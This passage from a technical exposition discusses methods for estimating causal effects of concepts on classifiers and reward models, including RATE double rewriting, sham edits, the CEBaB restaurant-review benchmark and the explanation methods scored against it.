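Side effects that occur in only one direction of rewriting don't cancel either. When GPT-4o made the answer about criminal justice positive again, the score rose from 0.039 to 0.109. Double rewriting therefore gives an effect of 0.070 for this answer, and single rewriting gives 0.068. Both estimates include any penalty from the reward model for the false claim.

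The cancellation also requires the score to be a sum, so that the concept has the same effect in tidy and untidy text. Suppose tone affects a reward model's score for a clean review but not for one full of typos. RATE compares two clean versions, so it would report an effect of tone even when the original review is full of typos and tone has no effect on its score. Reber and colleagues present these assumptions as sufficient conditions, showing that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate.

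### How well does double rewriting work?

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on cases where they expected the true effect to be close to zero. In the initial-vowel experiment, they added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, and gradually increased the share of misspelled words. As typos became more common, the simple comparison of original reviews and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

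They then measured the effect of a review's length on a classifier that decides whether the review is positive. They assembled sets of about 9,000 film reviews, with a stronger correlation between length and sentiment in each successive set. In the last set, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The estimate from the simple comparison varied greatly between sets. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed constant.

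Another test used 5,148 answers and the attribute "helpfulness", which should raise a reward model's score by some unknown amount. When helpful answers were made more likely to be complex, the simple comparison gave a larger effect. Both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewriting estimate varied less. This is evidence that RATE resists confounding, but it doesn't show that the size of the estimate is right.

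A method that shrank every effect towards zero would pass the tests with a known answer, just as it would pass the null-effect check for image generators. Typos are also an unusually favourable case, because GPT-4o corrects them whichever direction it edits the text in. A stricter test would use a concept with a large known effect and a side effect that occurs in only one direction of editing.

For leading reward models, whose true effects are unknown, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that reward models' apparent preference for long answers may come mainly from comparing answers that differ in other ways. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was supposed to correct several biases of an earlier model, including its preference for length. RATE's estimates suggest that the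 improvement was smaller than it had seemed, and that the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

### Sham edits

Double rewriting uses one edited text as the control for another. Sham edits, like the control edits described earlier for images, apply the same idea to any kind of input. A sham edit alters the input without changing the concept, just as a sham operation in a surgical trial omits the step under study. It could be a paraphrase of a review that keeps the same sentiment, or a patch of ordinary skin pasted into a photograph where the ruler would go.

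Such an edit is a negative control, so it should have no effect. If it does change the score, the investigator can subtract its effect:

$$[f(x_{\text{edit}}) - f(x)] - [f(x_{\text{sham}}) - f(x)] = f(x_{\text{edit}}) - f(x_{\text{sham}})$$

The original input's score cancels, leaving a comparison between two edited inputs. If pasting in a ruler raises a malignancy score by 0.12 and pasting in a patch of skin raises it by 0.05, the ruler accounts for 0.07. As with RATE, this assumes that the disturbance from pasting is the same in both cases and adds to the effect of the ruler. The patch should therefore have the same size and position as the ruler, since a faint or tiny sham edit would understate the disturbance.

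Reber and colleagues use a similar check on their rewrites. Rewriting a text twice with GPT-4o restores its original sentiment, so its score should return to about where it started. In a set of chatbot responses, the distribution of scores had shifted, which showed that rewriting had changed something besides sentiment.

However, passing this check doesn't prove that an edit was clean. The answer about criminal justice scored 0.107 at the start and 0.109 after two rewrites, so it would pass easily, although the version in between made a false claim. Sham edits detect traces of the editing process but not a second concept that changes whenever the target does, so someone still has to read the texts or look at the pictures.

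### Confining an edit to one concept

Recent work also tries to prevent unwanted changes. Rasal and colleagues' 2025 image editors let the user accept less of the requested change to keep the image closer to the original. The 2026 study of street scenes discarded edits that spread beyond the intended area. But an edit confined to that area can still change two concepts.

Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes confining the edit inside a language model's activations. The investigator collects pairs of texts that differ mainly in one concept, such as how respectful they are, and records the difference in activations for each pair. A principal component analysis then finds the few directions, *U*, that account for most of these differences. Any activation *h* splits into a part along these directions and a remainder *r*:

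$$h = Uz + r$$

The edit changes *z* and holds *r* fixed, and the model then decodes the result into text. Decoding may still introduce other changes, because the mapping from activations to words is nonlinear.

The method learns whatever changes consistently between the paired texts, so if the respectful versions are also usually longer, length becomes part of the "respect" direction. The proposal therefore also includes tests that can show the concept isn't separable. For example, different halves of the pairs should give similar directions, and movement along these directions should not closely track changes in length or predict the value of another concept. If the tests fail badly, the investigator reports that the concept can't be isolated in the model's activations. Even if they pass, Sood claims only to measure the effect of moving along the learned directions in one model, which may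 differ from the effect of respect as people understand it.

### Can anyone intervene on sex or race?

Some philosophers and legal scholars argue that social categories can't be changed one at a time, even in principle. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops this objection, which Kohler-Hausmann had raised earlier, using Berkeley's graduate admissions in the 1970s. Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments, women were admitted at about the same rate as men or a slightly higher one, but they applied more often to competitive departments. In Pearl's causal graph of this case, sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department. The direct effect is the effect of sex with the department held fixed.

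This calculation assumes modularity, the assumption that one can change one part of the causal system without disturbing the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works like this. In their view, people's view of mathematics as a subject for men is part of what sex is as a social status, just as hydrogen and oxygen atoms are parts of a water molecule. A whole and its parts don't cause each other.

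In an example from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, a causal graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass", and someone intervenes so that all Catholics attend a Saturday service at a temple. Modularity implies that "Catholic" would still mean what it means today and would keep all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is a conceptual mistake, because changing the practices changes the religion.

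If they are right, the ideal edit that Goyal and colleagues describe, replacing a male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position, depends on a questionable decision. It treats the face and body as part of the person's sex, and the clothes as separate. Someone else could reasonably say that the test of the classifier should include how doctors of each sex dress.

A common reply is to study something narrower than the category. Mossé and colleagues describe an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more invitations to interview. Changing the name on a résumé is a clearly defined action with a measurable effect, whatever race is. The experiment is even easier to run on a classifier, which can score the same résumé under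 both names.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection still allows this kind of measurement. They accept that an investigator could tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and observe the decision. But they deny that this would measure the effect of being Catholic apart from everything associated with it. So the disagreement is about what to call the measured effect and what it implies about discrimination.

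Other researchers have proposed that the relevant cause is the employer's perception of race, a signal of race such as a name, or any one of the many attributes that make up race. Mossé and colleagues don't think these proposals answer the objection, and want to keep the claim that race itself can cause worse treatment. They describe race as a summary of lower-level attributes, which may include names, education and family history, just as "red" summarises many shades. Changing race then means changing some of these attributes. They put race and its components in separate causal models at different levels of detail, so nobody has to change one while holding the other fixed.

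On this account, the experiment with names measures the effect of race only if causal consistency holds, meaning that all the lower-level changes that amount to a change of race have the same effect on invitations. This is much less plausible for race than for the bird that pecks at red things. An employer might respond to a name but not to a historically Black university, or the other way round. With a classifier, an investigator can change the name, then the university, then both, and see whether the effects agree. If they don't, "the effect of race" has no single value, but the effect of changing Greg to Jamal on these résumés still has one, and the investigator can report that instead.

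## What does the benchmark of rewritten restaurant reviews contain?

CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark) contains 2,299 reviews that diners wrote in 2010 on OpenTable, a restaurant booking site, along with rewritten versions that bring the total to 15,089 texts. Abraham and colleagues paid people to rewrite the reviews by changing one thing at a time, such as praise for the food. Such praise is easier to change on its own than a person's race, because an editor often has to rewrite only a few words. Researchers can use the rewrites to check whether an explanation method correctly predicts how a classifier's star ratings change.

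### Editing, labelling and rating

The work took place in early 2022 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In the editing phase, a worker received a review, one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise), and an instruction to make the review positive about that aspect, make it negative, or hide the writer's opinion of it. The worker had to keep everything else the same.

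In the validation phase, five workers labelled the aspect as positive, negative or "can't tell" (the text doesn't express an opinion of it). In the rating phase, five workers rated the whole text from one to five stars. The majority label or rating is the one that at least three workers chose, if there is one.

Abraham and colleagues illustrate the result with an invented review that is simpler than the real ones: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." It praises the food and the ambiance, criticises the service and doesn't mention noise, and its overall rating is four stars. Two edits for each aspect give eight new versions:

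| Aspect | New value | What the editor does | Stars | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Negative | Calls the lobster terrible | 2 | −2 |
| Food | Not mentioned | Leaves out the lobster | 3 | −1 |
| Ambiance | Negative | Calls the decor lousy | 3 | −1 |
| Ambiance | Not mentioned | Leaves out the decor | 3 | −1 |
| Service | Positive | Makes the waiter friendly | 5 | +1 |
| Service | Not mentioned | Leaves out the waiter | 5 | +1 |
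| Noise | Positive | Adds praise for the music | 4 | 0 |
| Noise | Negative | Adds a complaint about noise | 3 | −1 |

A friendly waiter adds no more than leaving out the rude one, because the scale stops at five stars.

Two texts form an edit pair if they come from the same original and their labels differ for only one aspect. The original forms a pair with each of its eight edits, and the two edits for each aspect also form a pair, so the nine texts make twelve pairs. In the pair of food edits, for example, removing the terrible lobster adds one star. The version without the lobster and the version without the waiter are not a pair, because they differ in both food and service.

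The real dataset has 9,768 edit pairs, with the most for food (3,505) and the fewest for noise (1,613). Only 468 of the noise pairs include a text that doesn't mention noise, so there is much less evidence about adding or removing a comment on noise than about reversing one.

### Why related texts stay together

The dataset has a training set, a development set for checking models while they are being built, and a test set. All versions of a review go into the same set. Otherwise a classifier could train on one version of the lobster review and then be tested on a nearly identical one.

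If any version of a review has no majority star rating, all its versions go into the training set. Every development and test text therefore has a rating that most readers agree on, so effects measured on the test set may not hold for more ambiguous reviews. The development and test sets together cover 544 of the 2,299 original reviews.

The training set comes in two versions. The inclusive one has 11,728 texts, and the exclusive one has 1,755, one from each group. A classifier that trains on both the four-star review with excellent lobster and the two-star version with terrible lobster can learn the effect of food by comparing them. This comparison is rarely possible with ordinary training data, because a diner usually writes only one review of a dinner. Abraham and colleagues therefore use the exclusive set to train the classifiers whose predictions they want to explain. BERT predicts the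 number of stars almost as well with the exclusive set (an F1 score of 0.70) as with the inclusive one (0.73), which has almost seven times as many texts.

The exclusive set still mixes original reviews with edited ones. Each training group has one original and between five and six edits on average, so about 85% of the set is edited if every text had the same chance of selection. If diners who like the food also tend to like the service, edits that reverse only one of these opinions weaken the correlation. A classifier trained on this set may then be less likely to confuse the two aspects than one trained on ordinary reviews.

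### How clean are the edits?

For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the aspect matches the editor's goal. Workers validated their own edits 642 times, but leaving out those workers' labels would affect only 24 majorities. Readers agreed less about the overall rating, and a majority chose the same number of stars for 88% of the texts.

The 99% figure is strong evidence that editors changed the intended aspect, but it doesn't show that they left the other aspects unchanged. The labels aren't always enough to check this because many texts lack some of them. For example, 14,065 texts have food labels, but only 9,541 have noise labels.

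An edit can also meet its goal and still change too much. Abraham and colleagues print eight randomly chosen pairs from the development set, and one of them consists of these two texts:

- "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!"
- "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!"

The first edit was meant to express a negative opinion of the ambiance, and the second was meant to hide any opinion of it. Three of the five validators chose the intended label each time, so both edits count as successful and the texts form a pair for ambiance. The rating rises from one star to five. Removing a complaint about the ambiance can't explain this rise, because the second text expresses the opposite opinion of the whole visit.

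In another of the eight pairs, the edit changes "a HOTEL restaurant" to "an extremely loud restaurant". The rating falls from three stars to one, but the edit also removes the comment about the hotel, which may have affected the original rating. Two of the eight randomly sampled pairs are therefore doubtful, which suggests that such problems are not very rare, though the sample is too small to estimate how common they are.

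In a third pair, one version says "The food was average", which three of five validators labelled as negative. The positive version calls the food "above average", and the rating rises from two stars to three. This counts as a change from negative to positive, just like a change from terrible to excellent lobster. The average effect therefore depends on how many strong and weak changes the dataset contains.

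The editors' changes also varied greatly in size. The size of an edit can be measured as the number of character changes divided by the length of the longer version, which gives a distance between 0 and 1. These distances cluster around 0.28 and 0.77. Some of the large distances probably come from deletions, since hiding an opinion of the food can mean cutting most of a short review.

### Two edits with the same goal

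The dataset contains two different edits for 176 combinations of an original review and a goal. These pairs show how much a measured effect depends on the editor's choice of wording. In 132 pairs, both edits have a majority star rating, and in most of these the two ratings differ by at most one star. The average ratings from the five workers usually differ only slightly.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that this variation has no major impact on the ratings. This is reasonable for averages over hundreds of pairs, because differences in wording mostly cancel out. But a one-star difference is about as large as the average effect of changing the service from bad to good, so a different wording could double the measured effect for an individual review or remove it. The benchmark scores explanation methods on these individual effects, so even a method that perfectly predicted the average over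 all possible rewrites would have some error.

Workers might also leave traces of their own writing style in their edits, and the same worker's edits can appear in both the training set and the test set. Abraham and colleagues checked for this by training a language model to identify which of the ten most prolific workers had written a text. It was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, so a worker's style is hard to recognise. However, this test wouldn't detect habits that all workers might share and that distinguish their texts from real reviews. Training a classifier to separate originals from edits would be a more direct test.

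### Do readers and BERT respond alike?

The star ratings make it possible to measure a concept's effect on human readers as well as on a classifier. For each edit pair, the effect on readers is the difference between the two majority ratings. For BERT it is the difference between the two ratings that the model considers most probable. The table shows the average effects in stars, with the signs arranged so that every change is an improvement:

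| Change | Measured on | Food | Service | Ambiance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | Readers | 1.84 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Negative to positive | BERT | 1.90 | 1.42 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Negative to not mentioned | Readers | 1.37 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Negative to not mentioned | BERT | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Not mentioned to positive | Readers | 1.02 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
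| Not mentioned to positive | BERT | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Abraham and colleagues call the two sets of effects "well-aligned" and conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. For a change from negative to positive, food has the largest effect in both sets, followed by service, ambiance and noise, and BERT's effects for food and noise are almost the same size as the readers'. But BERT's effect is 45% larger than the readers' for service and 37% larger for ambiance, which makes the description "well-aligned" hard to justify.

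BERT's effects exceed the readers' only when an opinion is reversed. When a complaint disappears or praise appears, its effects are equal to the readers' or smaller, so BERT probably doesn't overreact to comments about service and ambiance in general.

The two sets of averages may also cover different reviews. The effects on readers combine the training, development and test sets. The paper doesn't state which set the BERT effects come from, but it's probably the test set, which the paper uses to evaluate explanation methods. If so, BERT's averages leave out most of the reviews behind the readers' averages, including every group that contains a text without a majority rating.

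The averages also suggest a mismatch between the pairs used for BERT and those used for readers. The effects of the two smaller steps should add up to roughly the direct effect of changing from negative to positive. For every aspect, BERT's sum is within 0.1 stars of the direct effect, while the readers' sum is too large by 0.23 stars (noise) to 0.55 stars (food). These gaps should be similar if both sets of averages covered the same pairs and BERT usually agreed with the readers.

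Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap for service. The test set holds about 11% of the texts, so it should have roughly 95 of the 851 pairs in which service changes between negative and positive. If individual effects vary with a standard deviation of one star, the standard error is about 0.1, well below the gap of 0.44. The standard deviation of 0.04 that Abraham and colleagues report for BERT's service effect covers only the variation from retraining.

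The table supports the claim that BERT responds to the four aspects in the right direction and order, but it doesn't show whether BERT gives service and ambiance too much weight. Anyone with the public dataset could settle that question by calculating both averages on the test pairs alone.

The benchmark can work even if BERT responds differently from human readers, because an explanation method has to predict the classifier's response. If better service raises BERT's predicted rating by 1.42 stars, a method that predicts 0.98 because readers' ratings rise by that amount is wrong about BERT.

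The benchmark measures effects on readers' ratings, not on the ratings of the diners who ate the meals. Like a classifier, the workers had only the text. In a sample record on the project page by Abraham and colleagues, a diner complains that a restaurant was overbooked and didn't honour a reservation. The diner gave the restaurant two stars on OpenTable, while four of the five workers gave the review one star. The diner also rated the food, which the review doesn't mention.

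### Which reviews and concepts does it cover?

CEBaB covers one task, predicting the sentiment of a short review, and four concepts with three values each. All four concepts are opinions that someone can usually change by rewriting or deleting a phrase. A concept such as politeness may depend on the wording of an entire text, which would make it harder to edit and perhaps harder to explain. Good results on CEBaB are therefore weak evidence that a method will work for such concepts or for long documents.

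The sample is also narrow. All the reviews are in English and concern restaurants in the United States, and 1,076 of the 2,299 originals are about Italian ones. Most of the originals came from unhappy diners, with 1,451 giving only one or two stars on OpenTable. Abraham and colleagues state in their datasheet that they made no effort to cover restaurants, cuisines or regions evenly. They endorse using the data only for scientific experiments on sentiment analysis and for assessing causal explanation methods.

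Some reviews have no majority rating because the workers disagreed. *Dataset Card for "CEBaB"* describes a later version of the dataset that replaces the majority rating with the median, so every text has a rating even when the workers disagree. For example, if two workers give one star, two give two stars and one gives three, there is no majority, but the median is two stars.

### What the same diner would have written

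Editors have only the original review to work from. A diner who was served terrible lobster might have been angrier about the rude waiter, or might not have noticed the decor, but the editors' instructions rule out such changes. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), which used the human edits to train explanation methods, calls them "approximate counterfactuals" for the original reviews.

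Toker and colleagues make the stronger objection that scoring explanations against human rewrites tests how well a method imitates human editing, not how well it estimates causal effects. Some explanation methods ask a language model to rewrite the review and then measure how the classifier's output changes. These methods do surprisingly well on CEBaB, which Toker and colleagues attribute to people and language models both making the smallest edit that changes the concept. A language model can therefore closely match the human version when the text is short and simple.

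This objection is convincing if we want to know how a worse dinner would have changed the classifier's prediction. The human rewrite is then a guess about what the diner would have written, and a language model gets credit for matching that guess even if the guess is wrong.

It is less convincing if we want to know how the classifier responds when only the comments about the food change. A clean human rewrite makes exactly that change, so the classifier's response to it is a real causal effect. Predicting that response is then a fair test, although it can still favour methods that use a language model if the model and the human editors make similar edits. Suppose both replace "bland" with "delicious", and the classifier responds unusually strongly to "delicious". The language model's estimate will match the reference effect almost exactly, even if most other ways of praising the food would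 have had a smaller effect.

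## How well do explanation methods recover the effects measured in the restaurant reviews?

To score an explanation method on CEBaB, an investigator runs the classifier on both texts of an edit pair and subtracts one output from the other. This is the reference effect. The method has to estimate it without seeing the second text. Abraham and colleagues define the ICaCE-Error as the average distance between the reference effects *r* and the estimates *e* over *n* pairs:

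$$\text{ICaCE-Error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Dist}(r_i, e_i)$$

Each effect is a list of five numbers, the changes in the probabilities of one to five stars. The size of an effect, written ‖*r*‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. There are three versions of the distance:

$$\text{L2} = \lVert r - e \rVert \qquad \text{cosine} = 1 - \frac{r \cdot e}{\lVert r \rVert\,\lVert e \rVert} \qquad \text{norm difference} = \big|\,\lVert r \rVert - \lVert e \rVert\,\big|$$

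Suppose that making a rude waiter friendly moves 0.4 of the probability from three stars to four, so the reference effect is (0, 0, −0.4, 0.4, 0), with a size of 0.57. Four possible estimates get these scores, where lower is better:

| Estimate | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, half the size: (0, 0, −0.2, 0.2, 0) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Right size, opposite direction: (0, 0, 0.4, −0.4, 0) | 1.13 | 2 | 0 |
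| Right size, wrong ratings: (−0.4, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| No effect: (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.57 | undefined | 0.57 |

Cosine distance ignores size, so the first estimate gets a perfect score. The second estimate gets a perfect score on the norm difference, which ignores direction, even though it implies that a friendly waiter lowers the rating. L2 distance accounts for both size and direction, but it gives a better score to an estimate of no effect than to an estimate of the right size in the wrong direction.

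### How the methods make their estimates

For the invented review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, the question might be how the model's prediction would change if the service were good.

Matching, which Abraham and colleagues included as a simple baseline, uses another review that already has the desired labels. A separate classifier predicts the lobster review's labels for all four aspects, and the method changes the service label to positive. It then picks a random original review with the resulting labels, perhaps one about a pizzeria, and subtracts the explained model's output for the lobster review from its output for the pizzeria review.

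S-Learner comes from research on how the effects of a treatment differ between people. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the explained model's output from the four aspect labels. To estimate the effect of service, it runs the regression with the service label set to positive and again with it set to negative, then takes the difference between the two predictions. The wording of the review affects the estimate only through the predicted aspect labels.

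Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) works on the model's internal representation *z* of the review. It trains a linear classifier, with weights *w*, to predict the aspect from *z*, and then removes the part of *z* that lies along *w*:

$$z \leftarrow z - \frac{w \cdot z}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

A new linear classifier may still detect the aspect in what remains, so the method repeats the erasure. Abraham and colleagues ran ten rounds, although the classifiers did no better than chance after four or five. The estimated effect is the model's output for the erased representation minus its output for the original one.

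CausaLM also erases the aspect, but does so by training the language model further. An adversarial task penalises the model when the aspect can be predicted from its representation. A second task preserves information about the aspect most correlated with the erased one, and is meant to control for confounding, which INLP doesn't do.

ConceptSHAP divides a prediction among the aspects using Shapley values. Each aspect has a direction in the representation, as in TCAV. To measure what a set of aspects contributes, the method keeps only the part of the representation along their directions and trains a small network to map this part to an input for the model's final layers. An aspect's value is the Shapley-weighted average change from adding it to each possible set of the others.

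Abraham and colleagues had to adapt several methods to predict effects on single reviews. CausaLM originally estimated an average effect over a dataset, so they left out the averaging. They used the same calculation for INLP, which was designed to remove bias from representations of words. ConceptSHAP originally divides up a model's accuracy, and they replaced accuracy with the probabilities of the five ratings. The original TCAV score is a share of inputs, so they instead used the directional derivative for each rating, mapped to the range from −1 to 1. Because the original methods were designed for other purposes, poor scores for these versions are only weak evidence against them.

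### The scores from 2022

These results are for BERT with five ratings and are averaged over five training runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.03. Each random estimate is the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

| Method | Uses the aspect's new value | Uses predicted labels for all aspects | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Yes | Yes | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
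| S-Learner | Yes | Yes | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| ConExp | Yes | No | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | No | No | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | No | No | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | No | No | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | No | No | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random estimates | No | No | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In the table, matching is clearly best on the norm difference and ties with INLP on cosine distance, where the gap of 0.02 is within the variation between runs. It comes third on L2, the only distance that combines direction and size. S-Learner has the lowest L2 for this classifier and for the other three tested with five ratings (RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older kind of network). The table therefore supports a narrower claim than Abraham and colleagues' conclusion that matching is the best method at capturing both the direction and the magnitude of effects.

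On L2, most of the methods may be no better than always predicting no effect. That prediction would give an L2 and a norm difference that both equal the average size of the reference effects. TCAV's scores on these two metrics are nearly equal, at 0.82 and 0.78, and its cosine distance of 1.00 means that the directions of its estimates did not match those of the reference effects. Near-zero estimates would produce this pattern, so the reference effects probably average about 0.8 in size. Always predicting zero would then score about 0.8 on L2, which is as good as matching, INLP or ConExp, and only S-Learner does noticeably better.

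Matching does well on direction and size separately but not on L2, because L2 favours smaller estimates when the direction is uncertain. Suppose a reference effect has size 0.8 and a method's estimate has a cosine distance of 0.6 from it. If the estimate also has size 0.8, the norm difference is 0 and the L2 distance is 0.88. Shrinking the estimate to 0.32 raises the norm difference to 0.48 but lowers the L2 distance to 0.73. S-Learner's regression averages over many reviews, which tends to produce smaller estimates, while matching takes the full difference between two particular reviews.

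The matched review is also a noisy substitute for the human rewrite. Both the reference effect and the estimate subtract the output for the original review, so that output cancels when we compare them. Matching's L2 error is therefore the distance between BERT's outputs for the matched review and for the human rewrite. The score of 0.81 measures how differently BERT rates two reviews that are supposed to have the same four labels. These labels are coarse, since "positive" covers both above-average and excellent food.

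The case for matching is stronger when the classifier only has to tell good reviews from bad ones. Its L2 distance for BERT is then 0.19, compared with 0.31 for S-Learner and TCAV. But its cosine distance is 0.75, worse than ConExp's 0.64. With two classes, an effect can only point up or down, and many edits hardly change the output, so a tiny error can reverse the estimated direction.

### Was the comparison fair?

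The methods didn't receive the same information. Matching and S-Learner use the aspect's new value and predicted labels for all four aspects. INLP, CausaLM, TCAV and ConceptSHAP use neither, so they give the same estimate whether a complaint about the food turns into praise or disappears. TCAV is also limited because Abraham and colleagues trained its concept direction to separate reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that don't, grouping praise with criticism. A step in the food direction therefore means "more about food", which could raise or lower the rating.

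INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept. Each of the four aspects can change between its three values in six ways, which makes 24 changes in total, and only eight of these remove an opinion. Another eight start from a review that doesn't mention the aspect, so there is nothing to erase. The published scores average over all the changes, so they don't measure how well the two methods estimate removals.

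Even so, INLP matched the best score for direction. Removing a complaint and replacing it with praise both raise the rating, so an estimate of the removal's effect has roughly the right direction for the replacement too, but it is too small. For BERT, replacing criticism of the food with praise has almost twice the effect of removing it. This would explain why INLP does well on cosine distance but badly on the norm difference.

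Matching has its own advantage, because its estimate and the reference effect both subtract BERT's output for the original review. Suppose BERT assigns probability 1 to two stars for the original, four stars for the human rewrite and five stars for the review that matching picks. The reference effect is then (0, −1, 0, 1, 0) and the estimate is (0, −1, 0, 0, 1). Their cosine distance is 0.5, much better than the 1.00 for random estimates, even though the matched review is unrelated to the rewrite.

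Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, tested a version of matching that picks any review with the new value of the changed aspect and ignores the other three aspects. For BERT, matching on all four aspects instead reduced cosine distance only from 0.62 to 0.58, but reduced L2 distance from 0.96 to 0.81. So most of matching's success on direction in 2022 probably didn't depend on finding a review that resembled the rewrite.

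### Substitute models trained on rewrites

The methods in the 2022 comparison made no use of the human rewrites in CEBaB's training set. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* uses them to train a substitute for the explained model. The substitute *p* starts as a copy of the explained model *f* and learns two things at once. Given an original review *x*, it should produce the same output as *f*. Given the same review plus a marker *t* that stands for a change, such as "service becomes positive", it should produce the output that *f* gives for the human rewrite *x̃*. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

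$$\alpha\,H\big(f(x),\,p(x)\big) + \beta\,H\big(f(\tilde{x}),\,p(x, t)\big)$$

*H* is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between two lists of probabilities. After training, the method no longer needs rewrites. It adds the marker to a new review and computes *p*(*x*, *t*) − *f*(*x*).

A second version intervenes inside the substitute instead of using the marker. It reserves part of the representation for each aspect (192 numbers in BERT's case). To make the service good in the lobster review, it runs the substitute on another review with good service and copies the part reserved for service into the lobster review's representation. The substitute is trained so that its output then matches what *f* gives for the human rewrite. Only the copied numbers carry information about the change, so the substitute has to learn to store what it needs about service in that part.

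Human rewrites are expensive, so the paper also trained substitutes on pairs made by matching, each consisting of a review and another with the desired labels. There were 19,684 pairs with human rewrites and 74,574 matched pairs. For comparison, it gave the same kinds of pairs to S-Learner as additional training data and to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as examples in a prompt. GPT-3 then rewrote each test review, and the investigators ran the classifier on the result. The scores for BERT were:

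| Method | Source of the pairs | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner | Matching | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3 rewrites | Matching | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Substitute with marker | Matching | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Substitute with copied representation | Matching | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| S-Learner | People | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 rewrites | People | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
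| Substitute with marker | People | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Substitute with copied representation | People | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

All the substitutes beat the best scores from 2022. S-Learner hardly improved with the same additional texts, so more data alone doesn't explain the gain. The paper attributes it to the explicit training on how *f* responds to the changed text. That fits the results with matched pairs, where the substitutes clearly beat GPT-3 on L2 and cosine distance. But with human pairs, GPT-3 without any training did as well as the substitutes for BERT and slightly better than either for the LSTM. Good examples of rewrites seem to matter more than the choice between these two methods.

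The comparison with the 2022 results is also uneven, because the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, wrote both the rewrites used to train the substitutes and those in the test set. Someone who wants to explain a loan model or a medical classifier would first have to pay for thousands of similar rewrites, or settle for matched pairs. They would also need a separate substitute for each model they explain.

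The paper suggests that a substitute could replace the original classifier. BERT's substitute with copied representations predicted the star ratings almost as well as BERT did, with an F1 score of 0.69 compared with BERT's 0.70. It also predicted the effects on its own output better than the effects on BERT's, with an L2 of 0.38 compared with 0.45. Its reserved parts are somewhat interpretable. When a reviewer complained about loud music and praised the waiters, an attribution method restricted to the part for noise highlighted "loud". Restricted to the part for service, it highlighted "friendly" and "waiter" but also "delicious", which describes the pasta. Replacing the classifier may suit a developer who can choose what to deploy, but it doesn't help an auditor explain predictions that an existing classifier has already made.

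### The argument from order-faithfulness

Gat and colleagues argue that an explanation method should at least rank changes correctly. They call a method *S* order-faithful if, for any two changes *A* and *B*, its expected scores have the same order as the true average effects:

$$\mathbb{E}[S(A)] > \mathbb{E}[S(B)] \iff \mathrm{CaCE}(A) > \mathrm{CaCE}(B)$$

This requirement is independent of the distances in the benchmark. If two effects are 0.30 and 0.25, estimates of 0.26 and 0.28 are close but in the wrong order. Estimates of 3 and 2 have the right order, even though they are far off. The effects also have signs, so a change that lowers the rating by two stars ranks below one that does nothing. Ranking aspects by importance therefore requires taking absolute values first.

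They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, and that every method that uses only observed data fails to be order-faithful in some situation. To prove the second claim, they take a process that generates reviews and add a hidden confounder that leaves the observed data unchanged but reverses the order of two effects. A method that uses only observed data gives the same ranking in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

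The second part is convincing, but it shows only that ConExp and TCAV can rank aspects wrongly, not how often they do so in practice. The first part requires the classifier's average output for the approximate counterfactuals to equal its average output under a real intervention, which is a strong condition. It fails if a language model also corrects typos when it edits a review to improve the service described. It also fails if matching pairs two reviews that differ in an unlabelled concept. Matching is a calculation on observed reviews, so the second part applies to it too unless the investigator has labels for every confounder. Gat and colleagues accept a version of this limit, since they require a causal graph from which the effect can be identified.

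### Rewrites and learned matches

Gat and colleagues tested two ways to approximate counterfactuals. One is to instruct a language model to rewrite the review, changing one aspect and keeping the confounding ones fixed. They tried ChatGPT with zero and three examples, and trained T5, a much smaller language model, on CEBaB's human rewrites.

The other is a better form of matching. It is up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting, because it needs a language model only during training. The method learns a representation in which the most similar review is also the best match. For the lobster review and a change to good service, training uses four groups of texts, from best to worst:

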